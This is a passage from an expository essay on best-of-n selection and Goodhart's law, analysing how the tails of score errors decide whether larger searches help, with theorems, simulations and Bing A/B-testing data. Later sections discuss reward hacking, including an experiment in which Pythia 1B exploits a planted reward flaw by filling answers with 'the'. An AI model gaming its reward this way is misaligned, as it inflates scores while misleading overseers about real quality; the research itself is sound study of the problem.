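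A mixture of two normal distributions can fail the condition despite having a light tail. Suppose half the candidates are worth 1 and half 0, as before, but one error in a hundred comes from a distribution with a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1. A candidate that scores 3 is good 92 per cent of the time, since its error probably came from the narrower distribution. With a thousand candidates, however, the winner typically scores about 15. Its error almost certainly came from the wider distribution, and it is good only 54 per cent of the time. Q eventually climbs back towards 1, but only at scores in the hundreds, which no real search would reach.

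A firm could easily have errors like these if, for instance, a few of its pages received far fewer visitors than the rest. The firm would know which pages those were and could allow for it, but with an occasionally erratic automatic scorer, there may be no way to tell which scores are unreliable. In practice, the whole shape of the error distribution matters up to the highest scores the search will reach, and a light tail beyond that point helps little.

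Even normally distributed errors can make the top-scoring candidate worse than a random pick if they are not independent of quality, for example when scores vary more for bad candidates than for good ones.

### True value with no upper limit

So far the true values have had a maximum. Kwa and colleagues prove a matching result for true values that have a finite mean but no upper bound. The errors must be independent of the true values and satisfy

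P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0 as t grows.

Under these conditions, the expected true value of candidates scoring above t grows without limit as t rises. The proof compares candidates worth less than some level c with those worth more than c + 1. To score above t, the worse group needs errors at least one unit larger. The condition makes that extra unit of error increasingly unlikely as t rises, so the worse group's share of the candidates above t shrinks toward zero. Since this holds for any c, the average true value eventually exceeds every fixed level.

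The theorem concerns a score threshold, but it also applies to choosing the winner, because the runner-up's score acts as the threshold. Given that score, the winner is distributed like a random candidate that scores above it. As n grows, the runner-up's score rises without limit, and so does the winner's expected true value.

Normal errors satisfy the condition, but exponential errors do not, because their ratio stays constant. If true values are normal with a standard deviation of one and errors are exponential with the same standard deviation, the winner's expected true value never gets more than 1 above the average, however many candidates there are. With normal errors, that gain passes 1 at eight candidates and reaches 1.77 at a hundred. Unlimited improvement requires an error tail lighter than exponential, which is a stricter condition than being light-tailed in the usual sense.

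Simulations agree with the theory. Kwa and colleagues drew up to 65,536 candidates, with true values that varied twice as much as the errors, and repeated each search a hundred times. With normal errors, the winner's true value rose throughout. *Whether or Where?* reports simulations of up to 512 candidates, with true values spread evenly over a fixed range and six correlations between score and true value, from 0.5 to 0.95. The winner's true value rose steadily at all six correlations with normal errors, and Laplace errors never produced a statistically supported decline.

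Gao and colleagues infer from the normal model that if independent normal noise were the only problem with a score, true value would always rise with the score. An observed decline therefore means that something else is wrong.

### Why the score stops ranking the best candidates

Even when errors are normal, the correlation between score and true value among the top scorers weakens as that group narrows. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that it tends to zero, although extremely slowly. The next table applies the normal model with equal variances and again gives results in standard deviations of true value from the average.

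| Group of candidates | Correlation of score and true value | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Top 1 in 100 | 0.30 | 1.88 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 0.22 | 2.80 |
| Top 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.18 | 3.50 |

The correlation falls because the top scorers have similar scores. Among the top one per cent, scores vary less than a third as much as they do in the whole pool, but candidates with the same score still differ in true value as much as they do at lower scores. The score therefore identifies this group well but ranks its members poorly. Similarly, height distinguishes professional basketball players from the public much better than it distinguishes them from each other.

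El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat the loss of correlation as a very weak form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call Goodhart's law benign when the correlation vanishes but the true value still rises to its highest possible level. An auditor who finds a low correlation between score and quality among past winners therefore can't conclude that a larger search would be useless, since the normal model also predicts a low correlation. With exponential errors and bounded true values, the correlation among top scorers is exactly zero once the plateau begins, and a larger search is useless. To tell these cases apart, the auditor has to compare the average true value of winners from small and large searches.

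Majka and El-Mhamdi also drop the assumption that the normal errors are independent of true value. For jointly normal V and X, the share of the winner's lead in score that is real becomes

(Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / Var(S).

This share is positive whenever true values vary more than errors do, so the winner keeps improving as n grows. If errors vary more, a sufficiently negative covariance makes the share negative. Better candidates then tend to get lower scores, and adding candidates makes the expected choice worse.

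## With heavy-tailed errors, the winner can be no better than average

When errors are heavy-tailed and true values have an upper limit, picking the top scorer from a large enough set of candidates is hardly better than picking at random. The winner still has a high score, but almost all of it is error. This follows from how heavy-tailed quantities add up to large sums.

### One large error

When two independent errors with P(X > x) = x^(−3) for x ≥ 1 add up to more than 100, one of them nearly always makes up almost the whole total. A single error exceeds 50 once in 125,000 draws, so both exceed 50 only once in about 16 billion pairs. The sum exceeds 100 about twice in a million pairs. Both errors are therefore above 50 in only one in 33,000 of the pairs with such a large sum.

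Normal errors behave the opposite way. If two standard normal errors add up to 10, a pair of fives is about 70 billion times as likely as a ten and a zero.

Wierman, in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, calls the heavy-tailed pattern the principle of a single big jump. Distributions that follow it are subexponential, which means that for two independent draws X₁ and X₂,

P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) → 2 as x grows.

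The ratio is 2 because either draw can be the large one. According to IEEE's *Heavily-tailed distribution*, every power law is subexponential, and every subexponential distribution is heavy-tailed. The log-normal is also subexponential, as are distributions with tails like e^(−x^θ) with θ below 1. *From subexponential distributions to black swan dominance* (2022) argues that disputes over whether a dataset follows a power law or a log-normal don't matter for the behaviour of sums, because the largest term dominates in both cases.

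If a score's error has a heavier tail than the true value, an extreme score nearly always consists of an extreme error and an ordinary true value. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, consider tails of the form e^(−x^c). A high score most likely comes partly from true value and partly from error when c is above 1, but almost entirely from one of the two when c is below 1. When c is below 1 and true values are half as spread out as errors, the larger term is almost certainly the error once the score is high enough.

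### An example with Student t errors

Suppose again that half the candidates are worth 1 and half are worth 0. The errors now follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve whose tails are power laws with tail index 3. Its density is proportional to (3 + x²)^(−2), so the odds that a candidate with score s is good are

((3 + s²) / (3 + (s − 1)²))².

These odds peak at s = (1 + √13)/2, or about 2.3. The table compares them with the odds under standard normal errors. The last column gives the number of candidates, n, for which each score is typical of the winner under t errors, meaning that one candidate in n scores higher.

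| Score | Chance of being good, t errors | Chance of being good, normal errors | Candidates (n), t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 76% | 86% | 10 |
| 5 | 68% | 99% | 90 |
| 10 | 60% | 99.99% | 800 |
| 30 | 53% | nearly 100% | 23,000 |
| 100 | 51% | nearly 100% | 890,000 |

To score 30, a good candidate needs an error of 29 and a bad one needs an error of 30. Under the t distribution, an error of 30 is only 13 per cent less likely than an error of 29, so a score of 30 is only weak evidence that a candidate is good. Under the standard normal distribution, an error of 30 is less likely than an error of 29 by a factor of more than six trillion.

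The t errors have a standard deviation of 1.73, so part of the contrast comes from their greater spread. If the errors were normal with that standard deviation, a candidate with a score of 10 would still be good 96 per cent of the time.

The winner's score varies from one search to the next, so its chance of being good is an average over those scores. *Whether or Where?* finds by exact calculation that this chance is highest at 11 candidates, which is also the peak count, the number of candidates at which the winner's expected true value is highest.

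| Candidates (n) | Chance that the winner is good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 11 | 73% |
| 100 | 66% |
| 1,000 | 58% |
| 10,000 | 54% |
| 100,000 | 52% |

Increasing the number of candidates from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the overestimate from about 14 to about 65, although no candidate is worth more than 1. Someone who looked only at the winning scores would think the larger search had gone far better.

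### The general theorem

Kwa and colleagues prove that the winner can return to average even when true values have no upper limit. They use the name catastrophic Goodhart for cases where ever stronger selection on the score leaves the expected true value no higher than without selection. Their theorem has four conditions:

- V and X are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential.
- For some p greater than 1, t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0 as t grows.

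The conclusion is that

E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V] as t grows.

The fourth condition requires the tail of the true values to be lighter than the tail of the errors by more than a factor of t. Bounded or normal true values meet this condition whenever the errors have a power-law tail. If both tails are power laws, the tail index of the true values must exceed that of the errors by more than 1.

As with light-tailed errors, this result for a score threshold carries over to the winner of a search.

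The proof, which Thomas and Kwa first published in a technical post, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), starts from the chance of passing the threshold. A candidate worth v passes if its error is at least t − v. Compared with a candidate worth 0, its chance of passing is larger or smaller by the factor

P(X > t − v) / P(X > t).

The average true value above the threshold is therefore an average of V that gives each v this extra weight. The proof divides the possible true values into four regions, using a boundary h that grows with t but much more slowly.

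Most candidates have true values between −h and h. A heavy tail is almost flat over such a short range, so these candidates all have nearly the same chance of passing. With a tail index of 3 and a threshold of 1,000, a candidate with a true value of 5 is only 1.015 times as likely to pass as one with a true value of 0. With standard normal errors and a threshold of only 10, a candidate with a true value of 1 is almost 15,000 times as likely to pass as one with a true value of 0. Under heavy tails, the candidates that pass from this range are therefore a nearly random sample of those in it, and their average true value stays close to E[V].

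True values below −h are rare and need an even larger error to pass, so their effect on the average disappears as h grows.

A candidate whose true value is between h and t − h passes only if its error is also fairly large. By the single-big-jump principle, this combination is so much less likely than one huge error that these candidates add nothing in the limit, even though some are worth almost t.

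Candidates with true values above t − h nearly clear the threshold even without error. Each is worth about t or more, so even a small share of them could raise the average. The fourth condition prevents this by making them so rare, relative to candidates that pass because of their errors, that their share shrinks faster than their value grows.

Kwa and colleagues also simulated heavy-tailed errors in searches of up to 65,536 candidates. They combined three error distributions (log-normal, and t with three or five degrees of freedom) with two distributions of true value (normal, and t with ten degrees of freedom). In five of the six combinations, the winner's true value rose at first, then began to fall at around 100 to 1,000 candidates. In the sixth, where the tails of true value and error were most similar, it peaked near the upper end of the range. When errors came from a Lévy distribution,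 whose tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite, selection never noticeably raised the winner's true value.

### How fast the winner returns to average

The theorem gives the limit but not how fast it is approached. *Whether or Where?* derives the rate for bounded true values and independent errors with a power-law density f of tail index a. A high score s reweights each true value v by f(s − v)/f(s), which is roughly 1 + (a + 1)v/s for a power law. This reweighting raises the average true value by about (a + 1)Var(V)/s, so a high scorer's advantage is roughly inversely proportional to its score.

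Averaging over the winner's possible scores gives, for large n,

E[V_w] − E[V] ≈ (a + 1) Γ(1 + 1/a) Var(V) / μ_n,

where μ_n is again the typical size of the largest error, which grows like n^(1/a) for a power law. The same growth that inflates the winning score therefore uses up the real gain. With a tail index of 3, a thousand times as many candidates leave one tenth of the gain.

In the t example, the formula gives a gain of 0.197 over a blind pick at 100 candidates, while the exact gain is 0.16. At 1,000 candidates, it gives 0.087, and the exact gain is 0.083. From 10,000 candidates on, the formula is accurate to about one per cent.

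The winner's quality starts to decline after fewer candidates when the errors have heavier tails. For t-distributed errors, whose tail index equals their degrees of freedom, *Whether or Where?* finds that quality peaks at 5 candidates with one degree of freedom, 11 with three and 22 to 24 with five. Making the errors three times as wide lowers the peak quality but hardly changes the number of candidates at which it occurs. A firm that made its scores less noisy without changing the shape of the error distribution would therefore choose better pages, but it should not expect to search many more candidates before quality began to decline.

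### Why a peak can lie beyond every tested n

When the errors follow a power law with a light enough tail, the winner's true value can keep rising until the number of candidates is very large. *Whether or Where?* also simulated t-distributed errors, with up to 512 candidates. With six degrees of freedom or fewer, the winner's true value had clearly declined by 512 candidates at all six correlations between score and true value. With thirty degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512, although the same theorem guarantees that it eventually returns to average. The factor n^(−1/a) governs that return, and at 512 candidates it is 0.08 when a is 2.5 but 0.81 when a is 30.

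A rule of thumb from the same paper puts the peak at the number of candidates where the winner's error is typically about √a, because the logarithm of the t density falls fastest at that error. With thirty degrees of freedom, the rule implies a peak at roughly a hundred thousand candidates or more, so a firm with forty pages can treat such errors as practically normal.

A small search can also miss a rare fault. Suppose candidates are worth 0 or 1 and errors are standard normal, except that one candidate in 100,000 has an error drawn from a power law with tail index 3 that starts at 10. A search over 1,000 candidates has a one per cent chance of including such a candidate, and its winner is good about 97 per cent of the time. A search over a million candidates includes about ten, one of which almost certainly wins, and the winner is good only 54 per cent of the time.

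*Whether or Where?* proves that no test can rule this out. For any curve of results up to n candidates, some other scoring method gives almost the same curve up to n but returns to average with more candidates. Testing up to 1,000 candidates can therefore support a search of 1,000, but a search of a million needs other evidence, such as a direct study of the largest errors among known bad candidates.

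### How selective to be

El-Mhamdi and Hoang study power-law errors when true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They find that among the very top scorers, score and true value become negatively correlated before the correlation returns to zero. This follows from a property of power laws. If an error exceeds x, it exceeds x by x/(a − 1) on average, so the overshoot is proportional to the level. Among candidates that pass a high threshold m, those worth v therefore have an average score of

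m + (m − v)/(a − 1).

This average falls as v rises, because worse candidates need larger errors to pass the threshold, and larger errors overshoot it by more. The correlation can be as low as −0.5 when a is about 3. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a strong Goodhart's law, meaning that harder selection lowers the true value. However, the true value falls only towards the average, not below it.

The decline can happen even when the scores correlate almost perfectly with the true values. In one of their examples, the tail index is 2.5 and the errors' standard deviation is 1/256 of the true values', so the overall correlation is above 0.9999. The expected true value of the selected candidates rises at first, then falls sharply and ends at the level expected with no selection.

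From such cases they draw a rule: do not select a smaller share of candidates than

√(1/ρ² − 1),

where ρ is the overall correlation between score and true value. This expression equals the standard deviation of the errors divided by that of the true values. With a correlation of 0.9, the rule permits choosing about the top half. With 0.99, it permits the top 14 per cent, or roughly the best of seven. Choosing the best one per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995.

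The rule is too crude to be a general limit. Its derivation assumes errors that are very small compared with the true values. In the t example, the errors are about three and a half times as spread out as the true values, so the rule allows no selection, yet choosing the best of 11 raises the chance of a good candidate from 50 to 73 per cent. The rule can also be too strict when errors are small. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave the true values a power-law tail too, with tail index 6, and left the errors unchanged, the decline began only at about the top one in four million. No such limit applies to normal errors.

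They also tried log-normal errors, and in their numerical results the true value rose, fell and then rose again. They have no proof of the second rise and warn that the computation may be unreliable. Even if the second rise is real, the true value must eventually return to average by the theorem of Kwa and colleagues, because log-normal errors are subexponential.

### How far best-of-n moves a model

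Choosing among finished outputs is one way to obtain high scores from a language model. Another is reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself so that it produces outputs that a reward model rates highly. (A reward model is a trained model that scores outputs in place of a human judge.) Developers often add a penalty to keep the new model close to the original one. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

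D(P‖P₀) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/P₀(x)).

Here P₀(x) and P(x) are the probabilities that the original model and the new one give to output x. The divergence is zero if the two models are identical. If the new model produces only outputs from a set that the original's outputs fall in once in a thousand tries, and keeps their relative frequencies, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). OpenAI uses this quantity to measure how much optimisation a method has applied.

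Best-of-n also gives each output a new probability, so it too has a divergence from the original model. The winner's score rank u has density n·u^(n−1), compared with 1 for a random candidate, and the average logarithm of that ratio over winners is

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This comes to 3.2 nats for 64 candidates and 5.9 nats for 1,000. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 candidates, so OpenAI considers best-of-n suitable only for a small amount of optimisation.

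Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this formula, which many papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model has just two equally likely outputs, best-of-n can do no more than always choose the better one, so its divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, however large n is. The formula is nearly exact when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the n candidates. Its error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely output. For 1,000 candidates, the error is below 0.01 if no output has a probability above about five in a billion, which may well be true of long texts.

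### High scores at almost no divergence

Kwa and colleagues prove that if a quantity is light-tailed under the original model, a small KL divergence from that model can change the quantity's average only slightly. For a standard normal quantity, raising the average by g requires a KL divergence of at least g²/2 nats. A divergence of 5.9 nats can therefore raise the average by at most 3.4 standard deviations, and picking the best of 1,000 candidates by that quantity already raises it by 3.2.

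Heavy-tailed quantities have no such limit. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, another distribution exists with an average as high as one likes and a divergence from the first as small as one likes. The construction raises the probability of exceeding some very high level t to c/t and leaves everything else in proportion. Since the values above t are at least t, this raises the average by about c or more. The cost is approximately

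(c/t) · ln[(c/t) / P₀(X > t)].

If the tail is exponential, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, so the cost stays near c. If the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost approaches zero as t rises.

For a power law with tail index 3, let c be 10 and t be 1,000. The new distribution exceeds 1,000 once in a hundred draws, instead of once in a billion. Its average is higher by about 15, and its KL divergence from the original is 0.15 nats. With t at a million, the average rises by the same amount, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. Raising the average of a standard normal distribution by 15 requires a divergence of at least 112 nats. If c grows slowly with t, the power law's average rises without limit while the divergence still goes to zero.

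A further theorem extends this to language models, which generate text one piece at a time and are scored on the finished text. If the scores are heavy-tailed under the original model, another model can have an arbitrarily high expected score with almost no divergence from the original. If the true values are light-tailed, that model's expected true value is close to the original's or lower. The result does not require true value and error to be independent.

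Such a model behaves like the original nearly all the time and very rarely produces an output with an enormous score. Best-of-n differs because it searches for a high score every time, and its divergence usually grows with n. The theorem about thresholds shows that a larger search can lose its benefit, while the theorem about divergence shows that a high average score combined with a small divergence is no evidence of a better model.

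Other measures of distance penalize rare outputs more heavily. A later comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic* points to a theorem by Cassidy Laidlaw that limits the gap between score and true value using the chi-squared divergence. This divergence averages P(x)/P₀(x) over the new model's outputs, without taking logarithms, and subtracts 1. In the example, it is about 100,000 when t is 1,000 and about 100 million when t is a million. It rises as the outputs become more extreme, whereas the KL divergence falls.

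### Whether training finds such outputs

The theorems on divergence prove that bad models exist, but not that training will find one. Kwa and colleagues point out that when the KL penalty is a fixed multiple of the divergence, these models are only one of many families with very high scores. They think training is more likely to raise score and divergence together, which could leave room for real improvement. The two open reward models they measured also appeared to have light tails.

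They are less optimistic about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target. They imagine a model that can adjust the quality of its ordinary outputs, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme each exploit is. Once the expected score is high, almost all of it comes from exploits. Making them more extreme then raises the score much more than improving ordinary outputs does, and if the model has to sacrifice something to stay within the target, sacrificing quality lowers the score very little.

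Kwa and colleagues showed that this can happen by training a small language model, Pythia 1B, and treating an ordinary reward model's rating as the true value. They added an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The training software adjusted the penalty to aim for a divergence of 0.5. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than normal. Later it filled its answers with the word, and its scores passed a billion. The researchers built the flaw themselves and note that clipping extreme rewards would have prevented the outcome, so the experiment is little evidence of how often real training goes wrong. An error that large would also be easy to spot in a training log if someone looked at the highest scores and not just at typical outputs.

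### Why a return to average is not harm

A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objected to the word "catastrophic". The commenter argued that if the worst outcome is the same as not optimising at all, a developer might conclude that strong optimisation is safe.

With independent errors, selection does no worse on average than a random pick. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* gives a short proof. For any fixed error x, a candidate passes the threshold t only if its true value is at least t − x, and the average of the true values above a cut-off is never below the overall average. Since this holds for every x, it also holds when x varies. As before, the result carries over to the winner of any search.

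Thomas and Kwa replied that they had borrowed the word from "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model completely losing one skill while learning another. They also argued that the starting point may be bad. The average candidate from a language model is what the original model would have produced, so a developer who relies on selection to make outputs safe ends up with outputs no safer than before. A very capable system that acted no better than at random could do a lot of damage.

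An average product page does the kettle firm no harm, though the firm could have found one without a search. The firm is harmed if it trusts the page's score and, for instance, orders stock for sales that the page won't make.

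## When a few candidates are truly exceptional

The winner's true value returns to average only if true values have a lighter tail than errors. In some searches, true values may have the heavier tail, with most candidates ordinary and a few worth many times as much as the rest. A large pool is then valuable because a small one will probably contain none of those few.

Suppose true values follow a power law with tail index a, so that P(V > v) = v^(−a) for v ≥ 1. The top fraction q of candidates starts at a true value of q^(−1/a), and its members average a/(a − 1) times that level. The average over all candidates is a/(a − 1), so the top fraction holds a share of the total value equal to

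q · q^(−1/a) = q^(1 − 1/a).

The top one per cent of candidates account for 10 per cent of the value when the tail index is 2, and about a third when it is 1.3. A firm that tries forty ideas has a 4 per cent chance of including one from the top thousandth, while a firm that tries ten thousand will almost certainly include several. Whether the larger firm can recognise them depends on the errors in its evaluations.

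### Two power laws

When true value V and error X are independent and one has a much heavier tail, an extreme score nearly always comes from the one with the heavier tail. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* points out that the theorem about heavy-tailed errors also holds with V and X swapped, so if true value has the much heavier tail, the winner's error returns to average.

The table shows how the winner's score divides between true value and error in two example cases. In the first two rows, true value has a tail index of 2 and error has a tail index of 4. The last two rows swap the indices. In both cases, the power laws start at 1 and are then shifted to average zero. All figures are expected values, measured from the average candidate.

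| Tail indices | Candidates (n) | Winner's true value | Overestimate | True value of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value 2, error 4 | 100 | 15.6 | 0.23 | 15.7 |
| Value 2, error 4 | 10,000 | 175.2 | 0.02 | 175.2 |
| Value 4, error 2 | 100 | 0.23 | 15.6 | 2.5 |
| Value 4, error 2 | 10,000 | 0.02 | 175.2 | 10.9 |

When true value has the heavier tail, the overestimate is about 1.4 per cent of the winner's lead in score at 100 candidates and about 0.01 per cent at 10,000. It also falls in absolute terms, because a candidate worth 175 hardly needs a lucky error to win. The chosen candidate is also almost as good as the best in the pool. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 makes the choice eleven times as good, whereas it improved the choice by only about half with normal values and errors of equal variance.

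In the reverse case, the scores have the same distribution, because swapping which power law is the error doesn't change the distribution of their sum. Nobody could therefore tell the two cases apart from the scores alone, however many they collected. The larger search's winner scores eleven times as far above average as the smaller search's winner, but it is worth less. The pool of 10,000 contains a candidate worth about 11 more than average, but selecting by score almost never picks it.

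A few very lucky searches greatly raise the averages in the table. With 100 candidates, the winner's lead in score is below about 10 in half of all searches, while the mean is 15.8. A firm that depends on exceptional ideas should therefore expect most of its searches to do worse than average.

### Tails of nearly equal weight

If value and error follow the same power law, each accounts for half of the winner's expected lead, as in the normal model with equal variances. But *When is Goodhart catastrophic* finds that, with power laws, an extreme winning score in any one search comes almost entirely from value or almost entirely from error, with even odds. Half of these searches therefore find something exceptional, and the rest find an ordinary candidate whose score is far too high.

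Those odds change if the errors are twice as spread out as the true values. If both have the same tail index a, the error tail is then 2^a times as thick. With an index of 3, it is eight times as thick, so about one extreme score in nine comes from a high true value rather than a large error. The winner's expected true value still grows without limit as the pool grows, because the one winner in nine that is truly exceptional keeps getting better.

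In an intermediate case, the error has the heavier tail but the two tail indices differ by less than 1. Suppose the index is 3.5 for true value and 3 for error, and both power laws start at 1. Among candidates that score above 100, about one in eleven owes its score to its true value, and that fraction shrinks towards zero at higher scores. But those few candidates have an average true value of about 140, which raises the group's average by about 12.5. The average keeps rising with the threshold, even though a growing majority of the candidates above it have ordinary true values. Whether such a search is worthwhile depends on whether the chooser can repeat it often enough, and survive enough bad choices, to benefit from the rare success.

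### Ideas tested at Bing

The best-known measurements of heavy-tailed true value come from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, ask how a company should test ideas when the users available for experiments are scarce. (An A/B test shows a change to a random group of users and compares them with a group that does not see it.)

In their model, each idea has a true value V drawn from a known distribution. A test with k users produces a score S = V + X, where X is normal with variance σ²/k. The company ships every idea whose expected true value, given its score, is positive, rather than choosing a single winner. The average idea is slightly harmful, so the company ships nothing without evidence.

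The best plan depends on whether the tail index of true value is above or below 3. A preliminary version of the paper, *A/B Testing* (2018), explains the cut-off with a simple argument. Suppose the company ships only ideas that score at least five standard errors above the mean. It will catch almost every idea worth more than seven standard errors, and a standard error is σ/√k. If the density of true values falls like v^(−a−1), the value it catches is proportional to

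∫ v · v^(−a−1) dv, from 7σ/√k upwards,

which is proportional to k^((a−1)/2). When a is below 3, the exponent is below 1, and each additional user adds less than the one before. It then pays to test every idea on a small sample, since even a rough test will reveal the enormous successes. When a is above 3 and users are scarce enough, a small test reveals almost nothing useful, and the company should test fewer ideas more thoroughly. By this approximation, halving a small test costs about 10 per cent of its value when a is 1.3 but 75 per cent when a is 5.

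Azevedo and colleagues estimated the index from 1,466 Bing experiments, which averaged about 19 million users each. Their main metric was the success rate, the share of queries for which users found what they wanted. Most changes did very little. The measured effects had a standard deviation of 0.063 per cent, but the largest was a gain of 1.5 per cent, about 24 standard deviations from the mean. Practitioners valued a one per cent improvement at hundreds of millions of dollars.

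The preliminary version put the tail index at 1.15. A later overview, *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (2019), uses 1.31 and describes its parameters as close to the benchmark estimates for Bing. Both values are far below 3, and the variance is infinite when the index is below 2. The overview also cites evidence of heavy tails at Facebook and eBay.

*The inequality of A/B testing*, a marketing newsletter, quotes further results from a later version of the main paper. The top 2 per cent of ideas produced 74.8 per cent of the historical gains. Testing 20 per cent more ideas of the same quality, with the same total number of users, would have raised productivity by 17.05 per cent. The preliminary version put that gain at 18.49 per cent and found that a test with one million users captured 75 per cent of the value of a test with twenty million.

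A heavy tail also makes a high score more trustworthy. At the noise level of a typical Bing test, the 2019 parameters imply that an idea with a measured gain of 0.1 per cent has an expected true gain of more than four fifths of that. If true values instead had a normal distribution with roughly the variance seen at Bing, the expected gain would be only about two fifths of the measured one. Azevedo and colleagues therefore advise companies to discount small measured gains heavily and exceptional ones only a little.

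Testing many ideas can be good advice even without heavy tails. Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024) fitted normal distributions to the true effects in three Netflix programmes in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, and concluded that the company should test many more ideas, at least if tests cost nothing to run. They chose the normal shape for their model, so their results are not evidence that Netflix's ideas have a light tail. We also can't infer a heavy tail from the success of a company that tests many ideas.

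### What the success rate can and cannot reveal

The estimate for Bing assumes that all the error is normal noise, which is reasonable for random variation among millions of users. But if a fault in an experiment produces a huge false gain, the model will treat it as a huge true value. To guard against this, Azevedo and colleagues removed every experiment that showed signs of trouble. In one fault they describe, a change makes clicks easier for the software to detect, so users appear more engaged even if the change has made the page worse. They also acknowledge that if they did not know the distribution of the noise, they would need more data or other assumptions to recover the distribution of true effects from the test results.

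The assumption of normal noise may be less accurate in small tests. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the number of videos published by users of a popular platform, a count with a long tail. When they compared a group of 100 users with a group of 1,000, the test statistic's distribution departed visibly from the normal curve. Bing's tests had at least two million users each, so the problem hardly affects the estimates. But a small firm that follows the advice to use small samples might add heavy-tailed errors to the scores.

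Metric bias is another difficulty. In the Bing study, V is an idea's true effect on the success rate during a test of one to four weeks. If the company wants people to keep using its search engine for years, any lasting difference between that aim and the success rate is error, but the study would count it as true value. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, 2016) warns that short-term changes in a metric may not predict the long-term effect, and gives the example of raising prices, which probably increases revenue at first.

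Azevedo and colleagues also analysed two metrics of long-run engagement, which Bing's engineers considered more important than the success rate. The estimated tail indices were 4.0 and 3.8, both above the cut-off of 3. These estimates are weak evidence of a light tail, because the experiments barely detected any long-run effects. For one metric, the measured effects had a standard deviation of 0.158 per cent, the same as the average standard error. For the other, it was slightly smaller than the average standard error. Noise alone could therefore explain nearly all the variation. The Bing data support the claim that a few ideas greatly improve short-run success, but do not show whether a few ideas account for most of the long-run value.

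The apparent shape of the tail also depends on the metric in data from an online story platform. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) reports that story popularity there follows a power law with an index of about 1.5, while measures of deeper engagement look more like a log-normal distribution. Both shapes are heavy-tailed, but a log-normal tail eventually falls faster than any power law. The figures average over viewers and cover only stories that the platform's ranking system showed, so they are an imperfect guide to how much any one reader would value a story.

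Short-run metrics can still be useful. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Long-Term Experimentation* (Ting and Hung, 2025) shows that a more precise metric can be worth using despite some bias, even when the bias accumulates over many decisions. This result supports using a metric like the success rate for routine choices. It does not establish that the few largest gains on such a metric are real in the long run, and finding those few gains is the whole reason for a very large search.

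### Which tail is heavier by default

Thomas Kwa, who helped prove the theorem on heavy-tailed errors, expects errors to have the heavier tail by default. One reason is that measures often fail once people start to optimise them. Kwa thinks most measures work only because people notice when a measure stops tracking the goal and then repair it. Another reason is that reinforcement learning systems often find ways to get very high rewards without doing what their designers wanted.

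One reader who questioned Kwa thought that value and error might both have extremely heavy tails of about the same weight, in which case theory could predict very little. Kwa accepted that frequent correction might change the answer, because errors might stay smaller than true values if a reward model is as capable as the system it scores and its developers keep updating it with new data.

How much correction helps depends on how rare the remaining errors are. A developer who inspects 10,000 outputs will probably miss an error that affects one in a million, but a later search over a million outputs may well include it. Developers therefore have to correct rarer errors as searches grow, and they need a reliable source of true values to do so. When the true value takes years to appear, as with long-run engagement, correction will be slow.

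The answer also depends on the task. If an answer is either right or wrong, its true value has an upper limit, so any heavy-tailed error has the heavier tail. The kettle firm's forty pages are similarly limited because they all sell the same kettle and no page can have more buyers than visitors. Forty ideas for new products could differ far more, and a firm that measured their profits directly would have a much better reason to use a large pool. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* takes the cautious view that nobody knows how heavy the tail of true value is for something like a research plan, so it is safer to make the errors light-tailed. If the errors are independent and light-tailed, a chooser benefits from exceptional candidates when they exist and loses little when they don't.

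## When the size of the error depends on quality

The results so far mostly assume that a candidate's error is independent of its true value, but many scoring methods are more reliable for some candidates than for others. A teacher may recognise a brilliant or hopeless essay, yet grade the middling ones almost at random. When the size of the error depends on quality, a light tail no longer guarantees that a larger search improves the choice.

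### Accurate scores for the best candidates can hurt

A comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic* suggested that errors might not need to be independent of true value, as long as they are light-tailed among candidates with the same true value. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the errors also average zero at every true value. True values are standard normal. Candidates with true values between −1 and 1 have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all the others have no error.

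About one candidate in 800 scores above 6. Almost all of these are mediocre, because only one candidate in a billion has a true quality above 6, while a mediocre candidate needs an error of only 2.5 to 3.5 standard deviations to score that high. Average true quality is 0.89 among candidates that score 1.5, but only 0.29 among those that score 4. It then rises slowly, reaching 0.56 at a score of 10, which about one candidate in two million exceeds. If every candidate had the same noisy error, the averages at those three scores would be 0.3, 0.8 and 2.0, and they would keep rising without limit as scores increased.

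In their example, Kwa and colleagues say the selected candidate's quality approaches 0 as the search grows. The limit is actually 1, the top of the noisy range, because a candidate of quality 1 needs a smaller error than any other noisy candidate to reach a given score. With normal errors, that advantage grows with the score. Whether the limit is 0 or 1, a huge search selects a mediocre candidate.

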